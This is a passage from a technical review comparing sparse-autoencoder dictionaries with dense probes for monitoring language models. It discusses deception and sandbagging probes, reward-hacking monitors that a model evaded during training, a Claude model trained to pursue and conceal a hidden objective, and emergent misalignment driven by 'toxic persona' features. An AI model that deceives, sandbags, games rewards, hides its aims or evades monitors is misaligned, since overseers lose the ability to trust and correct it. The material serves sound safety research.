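A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is left out, while a retention near or below zero means its importance depends on a particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried the same information. Removing 22 such features on Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Identifying spurious features is therefore not enough to fix the probe.

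Adding a question to the prompt is a more reliable remedy, and it works with dense probes. In David and Fomin's tests on datasets left out of training, an instruction to classify the input improved detection in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The instruction usually still helped when they replaced the plain probe with an attention probe or another probe that reads many tokens.

### Personal data in real messages

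The clearest win for dictionaries on shifted data comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. The filter had to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten could remove these details before further processing.

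For privacy reasons, the developers could not train on real customers' messages, so they trained every detector on English and Japanese messages written by a language model and tested it on real ones. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal data. Llama-3.1-8B ran alongside the agent's main model and processed each message, and the probes classified every token separately. The dictionary had 32,768 features and came from an SAE that Goodfire had trained on English and Japanese text.

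On real messages, the dictionary probes had higher recall than the dense probes and lost much less performance in the move from synthetic data. Attention probes did better than plain dense ones but worse than the dictionary probes, even after extensive tuning. The dictionary probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model to find the personal data. Rakuten deployed the dictionary probes.

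A small text classifier, fine-tuned on the same synthetic data, matched the dictionary probes at marking the exact boundaries of each item and beat them under a looser standard that required only half of an item's tokens. Goodfire's argument for the dictionary is that one language model can serve many probes. An operator can easily add another probe without affecting the existing ones, whereas retraining a fine-tuned classifier may make it worse at its old tasks. Dense probes have the same advantage.

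Goodfire suggests four reasons why its results differ from earlier ones:

- The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other tests.
- The dictionary had only eight times as many features as the activation had entries, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. Larger ones may split concepts too finely for a small training set.
- The task was to classify individual tokens instead of whole prompts.
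- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama-3.1-8B does not officially support. On synthetic data, the dictionary probes beat dense ones in Japanese and in mixed text, but not in English alone.

Goodfire has not established which of these matters most. The choice of classifier may also have contributed. The best dictionary probe was a random forest and the best plain dense probe used XGBoost. Both methods build decision trees that check one input at a time, which works better when each input is a feature that represents a concept than when it is a single entry of a raw activation. But the attention probes don't use decision trees and also performed worse than the dictionary probe, so the classifier can't be the whole explanation.

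The task may have favoured the dictionary. A few neighbouring tokens are usually enough to recognise a phone number, while harmful intent can depend on the whole prompt. Personal data is also closer to the simple concepts that SAEs often capture in one or a few features.

### Choosing features before the data change

A dictionary can contain a feature that works on new data and still be of no use if the training data lead researchers to choose a different one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this by looking for a representation in Gemma 2 of whether a question is answerable. They chose single features and trained dense probes on 2,000 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with passages that may or may not contain the answer. They then tested both on four other datasets, including equations with an undefined variable and questions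 about the ages of celebrities and people with invented names.

On familiar data, the best features had an accuracy of about 0.8 and the dense probes about 0.9, but neither was reliable on other data. The best feature matched the dense probe on one set of short passages and did well on equations, but failed on yes-or-no questions. The dense probe did badly on the celebrity data. Ten dense probes trained on different random samples of the same data were very similar, yet their performance on the other collections varied widely.

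Each collection had a feature with an accuracy above 0.8, but the search on the original data had not found it, and choosing it would have required labels from the new data. Using up to five features in a probe improved results only on familiar data.

Deception detectors have the same difficulty. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deceptive replies. Smith and colleagues report that the Apollo team found dense probes outperformed dictionary probes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) reused four of Apollo's datasets. They trained a dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B activations from role-playing scenarios, then tested it on two datasets about insider trading and one on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Its AUCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on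 the insider trading datasets and 0.606 on the sandbagging dataset.

The activations contained enough information to do much better, since probes trained on the test domains had AUCs of 0.869 to 0.950. Yoo and Skapars therefore looked for better directions among 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the directions along which those activations vary most. They added components one at a time, each time picking the one that most improved a role-play-trained probe on labelled examples from the test domain. With 8 to 15 components, the probe nearly matched one trained on that domain. The original probe had relied on different components.

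That search needs labels from the new domain, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components by description. For each component, a language model read the eight texts with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described how the two groups differed, and rated how well that difference would generalise. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating twice.

| Test domain | All directions | 19 chosen by description | Chosen with test labels |
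|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, harder set | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

This result gives some support to the idea that readable directions can make a probe more robust, but the method did not require a dictionary. It worked much less well on sandbagging, the domain furthest from the training data. Yoo and Skapars used one model and one training dataset.

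Another possibility is that deception is too varied for a single probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, improved AUC by 0.032 with one general probe, but by 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. They chose the matched probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. The gap still suggests that operators should train separate probes for the types they expect, which again helps only with harms they can foresee.

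### Monitors for reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task, for example by filling an answer with keywords that the grader rewards. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) tests a monitor built from SAE features on versions of a model that were not used to train the monitor.

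They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking. They trained the SAEs and a linear classifier to tell the activations of the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's output over a reply's tokens and the model's last four layers, and raises an alarm if the average is above 0.5. They then tested it on versions fine-tuned on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% reward-hacking examples. F1 ranged from 0.760 to 0.946, with GPT-4o's judgments of the replies taken as correct.

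These scores are hard to interpret because F1 depends on how common the behaviour is. If 80% of the replies were hacks, flagging every reply would give an F1 of 0.89. The study also had no dense probe for comparison. The monitor converts the features into principal components before classifying them. This mixes the features together again and loses the supposed benefit of relying on a few separate concepts. The results show that a monitor can transfer between related versions of a model, but they don't show that the dictionary was necessary.

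*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (November 2026) uses a monitor without a dictionary to address reward hacking while reinforcement learning is still changing the model, so the training itself produces the distribution shift. In early experiments, dense probes that averaged over tokens or read only the last one were very sensitive to the length of the reply, and the model easily evaded them as replies grew longer during training. A form of attention probe replaced them and gave scores that were robust to length. Here too, how the probe pooled tokens mattered a great deal. Nobody has yet compared dense and dictionary probes directly on this task.

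### New combinations of familiar concepts

A monitor can also fail when every concept is familiar but the combination is new. Suppose a model has three concepts but its activations have only two entries. Fraud has the direction (1, 0), email has (0, 1) and poetry has (−0.6, −0.8), and each activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present. In the training data, fraud occurs only with email, which gives (1, 1), and the harmless texts combine email and poetry, which gives (−0.6, 0.2).

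A probe that uses the difference between these two has the weights (1.6, 0.8). The fraudulent email scores 2.4 and the harmless text −0.8, so a threshold halfway between them is 0.8. A fraudulent poem has the activation (0.4, −0.8) and scores 0, so the probe misses it. But someone who knows the three directions, and that at most two concepts are present, can work out that only fraud plus poetry gives this activation.

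Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran a larger version of this test with simulated activations. They trained each method on data in which the target concept occurred only with one half of the other concepts, then tested it with the other half. Besides dense probes and SAEs, they used a slower method that searches for the best strengths h separately for each activation y, by minimising

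½‖y − Wh‖² + λ Σ |hᵢ|

where W holds the dictionary directions and λ plays the same role as in SAE training. An SAE's encoder estimates the strengths in a single step instead.

With the true directions, the search gave about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. When it learned the directions from the data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a dense probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the dense probe at any size. Keeping the SAE's directions but replacing its encoder with the search barely helped, so the main problem was the directions. More training data did not fix them. The slower method also failed to learn good directions once there were thousands of concepts.

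Theory gives a reason to expect dense probes to struggle. Ignoring constant factors, reading 100 active concepts out of a million requires about 920 activation entries with a search for a sparse set of concepts, but about 20,000 with linear probes. Many language models have activation sizes between these two figures.

The evidence from real models is much weaker, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. On eight ordinary classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the slower method averaged 95.8% accuracy, dense probes 95.6% and SAE features 94.6%. DeepMind's dense probe still had an AUC of 0.999 on shifted data that paired harmful requests with jailbreaks absent from its training data. The simulated failure is possible in principle, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues have not shown that it is common in practice.

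### What separates the wins from the losses

A dictionary has more room to improve on a dense probe when the training data are poor. DeepMind's training data included disguised attacks and harmless lookalikes, and the dense probe made almost no ranking errors on new attacks. Goodfire had only synthetic messages to train on, and the test data differed greatly from them. The dictionary helped in that case. Poor training data do not guarantee an improvement, though. Fomin's dense probe on Llama-3.1-8B performed much worse on unfamiliar datasets, and the dictionary probe's performance fell even more.

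Results also depend on whether the dictionary has suitable features and whether training on the available labels selects them. Training a dictionary on relevant data can give it suitable features. Goodfire trained its own dictionary on both of the languages it needed, for a task that depends on a few neighbouring words, and chat data improved DeepMind's dictionary. In the answerability tests, suitable features existed, but training on labels from one dataset selected features that failed on others. An operator who expects a dictionary to help should therefore check that the same features remain important when each source of training data is left out in turn.

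Fomin's results on different models show that it is hard to predict from the task alone which kind of probe will do better. Once a dictionary exists, testing both is quick, because each logistic regression takes only minutes to train. The operator can leave out each source of data in turn, train both kinds of probe on the rest, and reset each threshold on ordinary traffic before comparing recall. Where there is enough data to fine-tune a small text classifier, it is also worth including, since in Goodfire's test it equalled or beat the dictionary.

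## Finding unforeseen flaws in the training data

Several probes in the previous section failed because of a pattern in their training data that nobody had noticed. The probes that Wang and colleagues tested, for example, had mostly learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets. In such cases the operator has plenty of labels, but a spurious correlation keeps the labels from isolating the behaviour, and test data from the same source doesn't reveal the problem. A dictionary might expose the flaw by showing which concepts separate the classes, even if it is no better than a dense probe at detection.

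### Reading the differences between the classes

The procedure begins with the same ranking as a dictionary probe:

1. Sort the features by how much their average strength differs between the two classes.
2. For the features at the top, read the automatic descriptions and the texts in the dataset on which each feature is strongest.
3. Look for a feature that should have nothing to do with the label, and count how often the pattern it responds to occurs in each class.
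4. Edit the data until the pattern is equally common in both classes, or drop the feature and retrain the probe.

For the third step, it helps to ask whether someone could change the pattern without changing the correct label. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind found such a pattern while preparing their data on harmful requests. One of the features that best separated harmful from ordinary prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the ordinary prompts contained questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. A harmful request is still harmful when phrased as a question, so a probe that relied on this difference would have missed it. The team removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets.

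Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks from a dense probe alone, but they didn't try reading the texts that a dense probe scored highest, which they suspect would also have worked. Counting the punctuation marks in each class would have been even simpler.

They also point out that the dictionary need not belong to the model the operator wants to monitor, because the flaw is in the data. Someone building a probe for a large model without an SAE can check the training data with a smaller open model and a dictionary that is free to download. This avoids training a new dictionary, which is the most expensive part of using one.

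### Full stops, text length and wrong labels

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for distinguishing human writing from text generated by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatically generated description referred to statistical or numerical data, but the feature was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers looked at the last token of each text and found that the AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Their probes read only the last token, so they could easily use this difference to classify the texts.

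The researchers made the same discovery with a dense probe. They ran the probe, which they had trained for this task, on more than 2.5 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. Apart from the start-of-text marker, most were punctuation.

The descriptions were misleading in other datasets too. One feature, described as detecting mathematical or programming notation, had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three tasks about different news topics. A feature that detected a single topic could not do this on all three, and Kantamneni and colleagues attribute the result to the length of the texts. Another feature, described as responding to strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. An operator should therefore read the example texts as well as the descriptions, and be suspicious of any feature that does well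 on several unrelated tasks.

The labels can also be wrong. CoLA is a widely used collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences and read the ones where it was strong but the label was "grammatical". Many were clearly mislabelled, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." They then had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority disagreed with the label on 25% of them. An earlier check with native speakers had found only 13% disagreement, so the true error rate is uncertain.

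Here too, a dense probe trained on the original labels revealed the problem. Of the sentences labeled grammatical, the five that the probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical included the sentence about tobacco and "Susan hopes herself to sleep."

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the single feature with the dense probe and a 128-feature dictionary probe, using the panel's verdicts as the correct answers. All three were about equally accurate overall, but on the sentences where the panel had overruled the label, the single feature was the most accurate and the dense probe the least. A detector with one feature has little to fit except a threshold, so it can't easily learn the annotators' mistakes. Since the single feature was no better overall, though, it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, for example, a detector that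 is right on 60% of those sentences and 80% of the rest is 75% accurate overall, the same as the original labels. Such a feature is more useful for finding suspect labels than for replacing the probe.

### A flaw that the test sets share

At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues looked for flaws in the training data by examining the features with the largest weights in their bioweapon classifiers. When they trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts, they often found a feature that responded to academic formatting instructions, such as word counts or italics. Its large negative weight pushed the classifier towards "harmless". In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts, and a strong majority of those prompts were harmless.

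Sorting features by the difference in their average strength between classes might not have found this one. In a dataset of 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, for example, a feature might be active on 108 of the harmless prompts and 12 of the harmful ones. Nine in ten of the prompts that activate it are harmless, so a classifier benefits from giving it a large weight. But it is inactive on nearly four fifths of the harmless prompts, which keeps its average strength low in both classes. Features that are active on most texts can easily have larger differences, so an operator should check both the features with the largest differences and those with the largest weights.

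Bricken and colleagues then set the feature to zero and retrained the classifier. Performance fell on most of the synthetic test sets, probably because they contained the same spurious correlation and the retrained classifier no longer relied on it. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the feature was a legitimate sign of harmlessness. To find out whether a repair has worked, an operator needs test data without the flaw. The prompts written by people were the closest to this, and performance on them stayed about the same.

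For comparison, the researchers took the entries of the raw activations with the largest weights and read the texts on which each entry was highest. Many of these texts thanked the reader for their help, which is also suspicious but is a different pattern from the academic formatting. Bricken and colleagues didn't read the texts that scored highest on the complete dense probe, a check that Kantamneni and colleagues later made, so it is unclear whether doing so would have revealed the formatting.

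Kantamneni and colleagues' comparisons also somewhat favor the dense probe, because in both cases they found the flaw with the dictionary first and then checked whether the dense probe could reveal it. Someone who didn't already know about the full stops might see a list of punctuation marks and not suspect a flaw. A fairer test would give each person flawed datasets and only one of the two tools, but none of the three studies did this.

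Kantamneni and colleagues also note that a dense probe mixes all the patterns it has learned into a single ranking, while a dictionary lists them separately. If a dataset has three flaws, the most obvious one may dominate the dense probe's top texts, and the operator would have to fix it and retrain the probe to see the next one.

### Removing features from a classifier

Editing the data is difficult when the unwanted pattern occurs in every example of one class and in none of the other. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested a method for this situation on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses, using a training set in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses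 and female nurses.

Their method, called SHIFT, uses dictionaries for many parts of the language model. It first estimates how much the classifier depends on each feature. If L is the classifier's loss on a biography and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, switching the feature off changes the loss by about

−fᵢ · ∂L/∂fᵢ

For example, if a feature has a strength of 3 and each unit of strength lowers the loss by 0.2, switching the feature off raises the loss by about 0.6. The effect per unit can vary with the strength, so the researchers averaged it over ten points between zero and the actual strength. Estimating the effect this way is much faster than rerunning the model for every feature.

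They kept the features with the largest effects, 67 for the small model Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma-2-2B. A person then examined each feature's strongest examples and the words it made the model more likely to produce, and judged whether it was relevant to the profession. They rejected 55 features in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, many of them related to gender. To remove these, the researchers replaced each activation x with

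x′ = x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ

where the sum covers the rejected features and dᵢ is each feature's direction. The later layers of the model then worked from x′. Finally, they retrained the classifier on the same biographies as before.

The table gives the accuracy on the balanced test set. A classifier that ignores gender should predict it correctly only 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
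|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Rejected features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Rejected features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.2% | 50.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After retraining, both classifiers matched ones trained on balanced data, even though their own training data included no male nurses or female professors. The concept bottleneck, which gives the classifier only a text's similarity to each of a set of concepts, also worked without balanced data but was less accurate. The same procedure with neurons failed because hardly any neurons were interpretable.

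Marks and colleagues needed no gender labels because they relied on a person's judgement. Labels would have helped to find the features that predict gender when profession is held constant. Instead, the person could see that a feature was active on words such as "she" and knew that this should not matter. Even if every nurse in the data is a woman, a person can tell the features for "she" and "nursing" apart because they are active on different words.

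That also makes the task easy. The LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that removing just ten features immediately after the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with others, raised Pythia's accuracy to 85.6%, compared with 88.5% when all 55 were removed. The post also reports a test that used no dictionary. Pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mr" were deleted from the biographies, and a linear probe trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% accuracy, about the same as the full method.

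The probe in that test read layer 1, but Marks and colleagues had used layer 4, where deleting the words gave only 86.5%. If the author chose layer 1 because it did best on the balanced data, that choice used information the method is supposed to work without. Still, the result shows that the task hardly needs a language model, let alone a dictionary. Samuel Marks accepted the criticism in a reply. He added that SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it might fail wherever deleting words fails. He also noted that SHIFT can expose a correlation nobody has noticed, while deleting words requires knowing about the correlation beforehand.

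In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2026) provide some evidence that feature removal can be precise in a larger model. In Gemma-2-9B, they removed features that contributed to stereotypes about race, gender and profession. This weakened the stereotypes but left the model just as good at recognising demographic groups from names. However, they were changing the model's own behaviour, not repairing a classifier trained on flawed labels.

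Removing features can also fail because other features carry the same information. When Fomin dropped 14 unreliable features from his probe, for example, its AUC barely changed. Goodfire warns of a similar problem when developers remove a direction while training the language model itself. If the data reward learning a concept, the model eventually learns to represent it differently.

### Can people make the missing data?

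Many researchers value dictionaries mainly for finding problems that nobody anticipated. In a discussion of DeepMind's results, Marks estimated that such discoveries account for perhaps 35% of the expected value of interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. He thinks most of the value lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when no data isolate the part that matters. On Bias in Bios, he was impressed that people could remove the influence of gender without labels for it. He wasn't sure that interpretability had helped to discover the correlation with gender.

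His more worrying example is a model that tells people what they already believe instead of what it considers correct. If the graders know the truth, both habits lead to the same answers and the same rewards, so labels from those answers can't show which habit the model has learned.

Another participant doubted that the problem would arise in practice if people put significant effort into creating the missing data, since interpretability takes significant effort too. The cases in this section mostly support that reply. DeepMind could have had the harmful instructions rewritten as questions. Swapping the pronouns in a female nurse's biography produces an approximate biography of a male nurse. Von Klinski and colleagues broke the link between persona and falsehood in their lie-detection data by collecting true and false answers under the same persona prompt. In each case, the pattern was easy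 to separate from the label once somebody had identified it. Noticing the pattern was the hard part, and Marks values that part of interpretability less.

The reply is less convincing for the model that tells people what they already believe. To distinguish this habit from telling the truth, someone has to find questions that the graders get wrong but the model could answer correctly. One way is to have non-experts grade answers to questions that experts can answer. But a probe trained on those questions would also have to work on ones that no expert can answer, and nobody could check whether it did.

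Removing features has the same difficulty, though. A feature for what is true and a feature for what people believe would be active on the same sentences wherever people are right. Telling them apart requires texts in which people are wrong, and those texts could just as well be used to train a dense probe, which may need only a handful.

Marks's argument is stronger when people can recognise the unwanted pattern but can't edit it out of the data. Suppose an AI agent has sabotaged its work four times, always in the same customer's code. An operator can't move these incidents to another customer by rewriting the transcripts, because rewritten transcripts, like forced examples, are a poor substitute for real ones. But the operator could read the features that separate the four incidents from ordinary work and remove those that respond to the customer's product names or programming style.

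Nobody has shown that this works on a realistic failure. Marks considers it a fair test of interpretability to let people choose which features a probe may use, but not to simply restrict the probe to a few features. In the closest test so far, Kantamneni and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 rank features by their descriptions, which recovered only a small part of the performance lost on shifted data. A harder test, proposed in the post on SHIFT, would be to use feature removal to improve Apollo Research's deception probes, which deleting a list of words probably wouldn't improve.

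## Searching a dictionary for a failure nobody named

Even flawed labels give an investigator two classes to compare. When nobody has named the failure, the investigator has to divide the data some other way, such as by which version of a model wrote each reply. A dictionary can then show which features differ between the two groups.

### From two sets of texts to a tested hypothesis

The search has five steps:

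1. Choose two sets of texts that should differ in only one respect. They could be the replies of an old and a new version of a model to the same prompts, or conversations that users rated well and badly.
2. Pass the activations for both sets through the same SAE, and measure how often each feature is active in each set.
3. Rank the features by the difference and inspect the top ones, as in the search for flawed training data.
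4. Write down a hypothesis about behaviour, such as "the new version mentions goblins more often".
5. Test the hypothesis without the dictionary, by having a person or a language model mark which of a fresh set of replies show the behaviour.

The fresh replies matter because a large dictionary always produces some differences by chance. With 16,384 features and no real difference between the sets, about 819 features would pass a 5% significance test. An investigator can either require much stronger evidence for every feature or test a short list of hypotheses on replies that weren't used to choose them.

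Rare failures take a lot of text to find. Suppose 0.2% of the old version's replies mention goblins and 0.55% of the new version's do, a rise of 175%. An investigator testing 16,384 features needs about 13,000 replies from each version to have an even chance of telling that rise from luck. Testing a short list of 20 hypotheses would take about 5,600 from each, if the list includes goblins.

They might not, because harmless differences in style can be far larger than 0.35 percentage points. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used features to list how commercial models' responses differ. Grok-4's rate of offering further help was 46 points higher than GPT-5's, and its rate of asking the user for more context was higher by about the same margin. The list also included differences in disclaimers, corrupted characters, and backticks around code. Ranking features by the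 ratio between the two rates would move the goblins up, but it would also move up many rare features that mean nothing.

The choice of sets also limits what the search can find. If both versions of a model flatter their users equally, comparing them will not reveal the flattery.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues think dictionaries are best at this kind of search, and that this explains why dictionaries have a mixed record. Dictionaries lost in tests where researchers began with a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, asked whether a name belonged to a basketball player. They won when researchers began with a question and had to find the concept that answered it, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. That concept can be a familiar one, since a researcher who understands surprise may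 still not know beforehand that it attracts clicks.

They argue that an SAE helps with such questions because it reduces an unmanageable number of possible concepts to a list short enough to search but still specific. Their example is work by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". A feature for rabbits was active before the model had written any of the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that altered the model's activations confirmed this. A feature for animals in general would not have shown whether the model had planned that rhyme.

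Peng and colleagues also point out that errors do less harm in a search than in a detector. A feature that is active on only half of the headlines about surprise is a poor detector of surprise, but it may still lead researchers to the right hypothesis. A language model can then mark every headline for surprise without the feature. This check removes false hypotheses, but it can't recover a concept that the dictionary has no feature for.

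The title of the original 2025 paper advised against using SAEs to act on known concepts. In the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Peng and colleagues argue only that SAEs may be less effective at such tasks, and they mention increasingly positive results on those tasks too.

Their account explains why a dense probe is the wrong baseline for this task. But a language model can also read two sets of texts and propose differences without a dictionary, so the case for dictionaries depends on how they compare with that method.

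### What predicts an outcome

The main quantitative evidence on that question comes from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), by the same five people. Their method takes a set of texts and an outcome for each one, such as how many people clicked on a headline, and returns short descriptions of what predicts the outcome:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, a single vector that summarises it, and train a small SAE with roughly a thousand features on these vectors.
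2. Predict the outcome from the features with an L1-penalised regression, adjusting the penalty until exactly 20 features have non-zero weights.
3. Have GPT-4o write several automatic descriptions of each chosen feature, and keep the one that best predicts the feature.

Movva and colleagues also prove how accurate a description has to be. Scale the outcome to lie between 0 and 1. Let S be the difference in average outcome between texts on which a feature is active and the rest, and S′ the difference between texts that contain the described concept and the rest. Some of the texts with the concept activate the feature, and some of the texts that activate the feature contain the concept. Let q be the smaller of these two shares. Then

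S′ ≥ S − (1 − q)/r

where r is the share of texts that lack the concept or the share that don't activate the feature, whichever is smaller. If S is 0.16 and r is 0.9, the guarantee is empty unless q exceeds about 0.86. An automatic description can easily be less accurate than that, so a strong feature doesn't guarantee a good hypothesis.

They compared the method with three others. BERTopic groups the texts into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to label its neurons. HypoGeniC gives a language model labelled examples and prompts it for hypotheses directly. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, and GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts contained each concept. They then put all 20 hypotheses into one regression and used a strict significance test to identify which still predicted the outcome.

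| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Many of the findings were new. Economists had already listed 300 phrases that distinguish Republican from Democratic speeches, and these predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from the SAE method raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant after controlling for the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. For example, where the 300 phrases included "oil companies" as a sign of a Democratic speaker, the SAE method identified criticism of oil companies.

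The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the methods that rely most on language models. HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the GPT-4o that described the SAE's features. Both HypoGeniC and NLParam received at most 20,000 texts, because marking every text with a language model is expensive, while the SAE method used 114,000 speeches. Both methods would probably do better with today's models, which are much stronger and can process far more text at once.

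The method needs an outcome to predict, which is the main difficulty for someone looking for an unanticipated failure. It also needs a lot of data, since the smallest of the three datasets had 8,800 training examples. It uses embeddings of finished text instead of a model's activations, so it can't find anything the text doesn't show.

Some outcomes are already recorded in the data, such as which version of a model wrote a reply, which of two replies people preferred, or what reward a model received in training. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which Movva and others looked for features that predict people's preferences in data meant for training chatbots. They found that the data favoured toxic replies and penalised replies that emphasised environmental sustainability. OpenAI traced its models' mentions of goblins to a reward that favoured answers mentioning creatures, so a search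 for features that predict that reward might have revealed the problem before users saw it.

When the two sets of texts also differ in topic or length, the top features may reflect only those differences. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the regression to control for them, but an investigator still has to know which ones to control for.

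### A hidden objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of whether investigators could find a flaw in a language model without knowing in advance what it was. One group of researchers altered Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four other teams had to work out what was wrong with it.

The flaw concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Haiku on documents describing all 52, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Haiku then exploited the other five too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit this.

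The teams received different levels of access to the model and its training data. After a period of open investigation, Anthropic told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for its cause and for a list of other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the training data, failed. The successful teams all found the small set of documents about reward models, and could then read the list there or ask the model about it.

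The fastest team used a dictionary, and its search took 90 minutes. One researcher gave the model the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of these features was most active on training documents about reward models' mistakes.

The dictionary was not needed to find the documents. The prompt and the documents both discuss AI systems that behave in unintended ways, so Anthropic tried using the same prompt as the query in a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query. This found the documents just as well, which weakens the initial impression that the team had extracted knowledge the model was hiding.

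Semantic search failed in a harder case. Suppose an investigator wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for the omelette recipe finds only more recipes. But some of the dictionary features active while the model writes the recipe are about the mistakes of reward models, a topic that shares no vocabulary with the recipe. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

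Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and says the work doesn't show whether interpretability helps with real audits. A real flaw may not have a small set of documents that explains it. The search for a cause also started with a behaviour that somebody had noticed, the chocolate in the recipes, which is visible to anyone who reads them.

### Personas that fine-tuning strengthens

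OpenAI has applied the procedure to two versions of a model. Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. To explain this effect, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a field such as health, law or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice might suggest robbing a bank.

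The team had an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on ordinary text from before the fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, and ranked the features by how much their average strength rose from the original model to the fine-tuned one. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features separately, adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, and counted the malicious answers.

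Ten features influenced misalignment most. The strongest, which the researchers named "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm. Steering with these features made the original GPT-4o malicious, and steering in the opposite direction made the fine-tuned models behave better. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had learned from ordinary text to imitate morally dubious characters, and that training on bad advice strengthened the imitation because such characters give bad advice.

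An investigator who read only the first few features in the ranking would have missed all ten. The toxic persona feature ranked 10th, the next three persona features ranked 31st, 55th and 89th, and the last of the ten ranked 573rd. Without a test for malicious answers, the investigator would have had to recognise the ten by their descriptions among hundreds of others.

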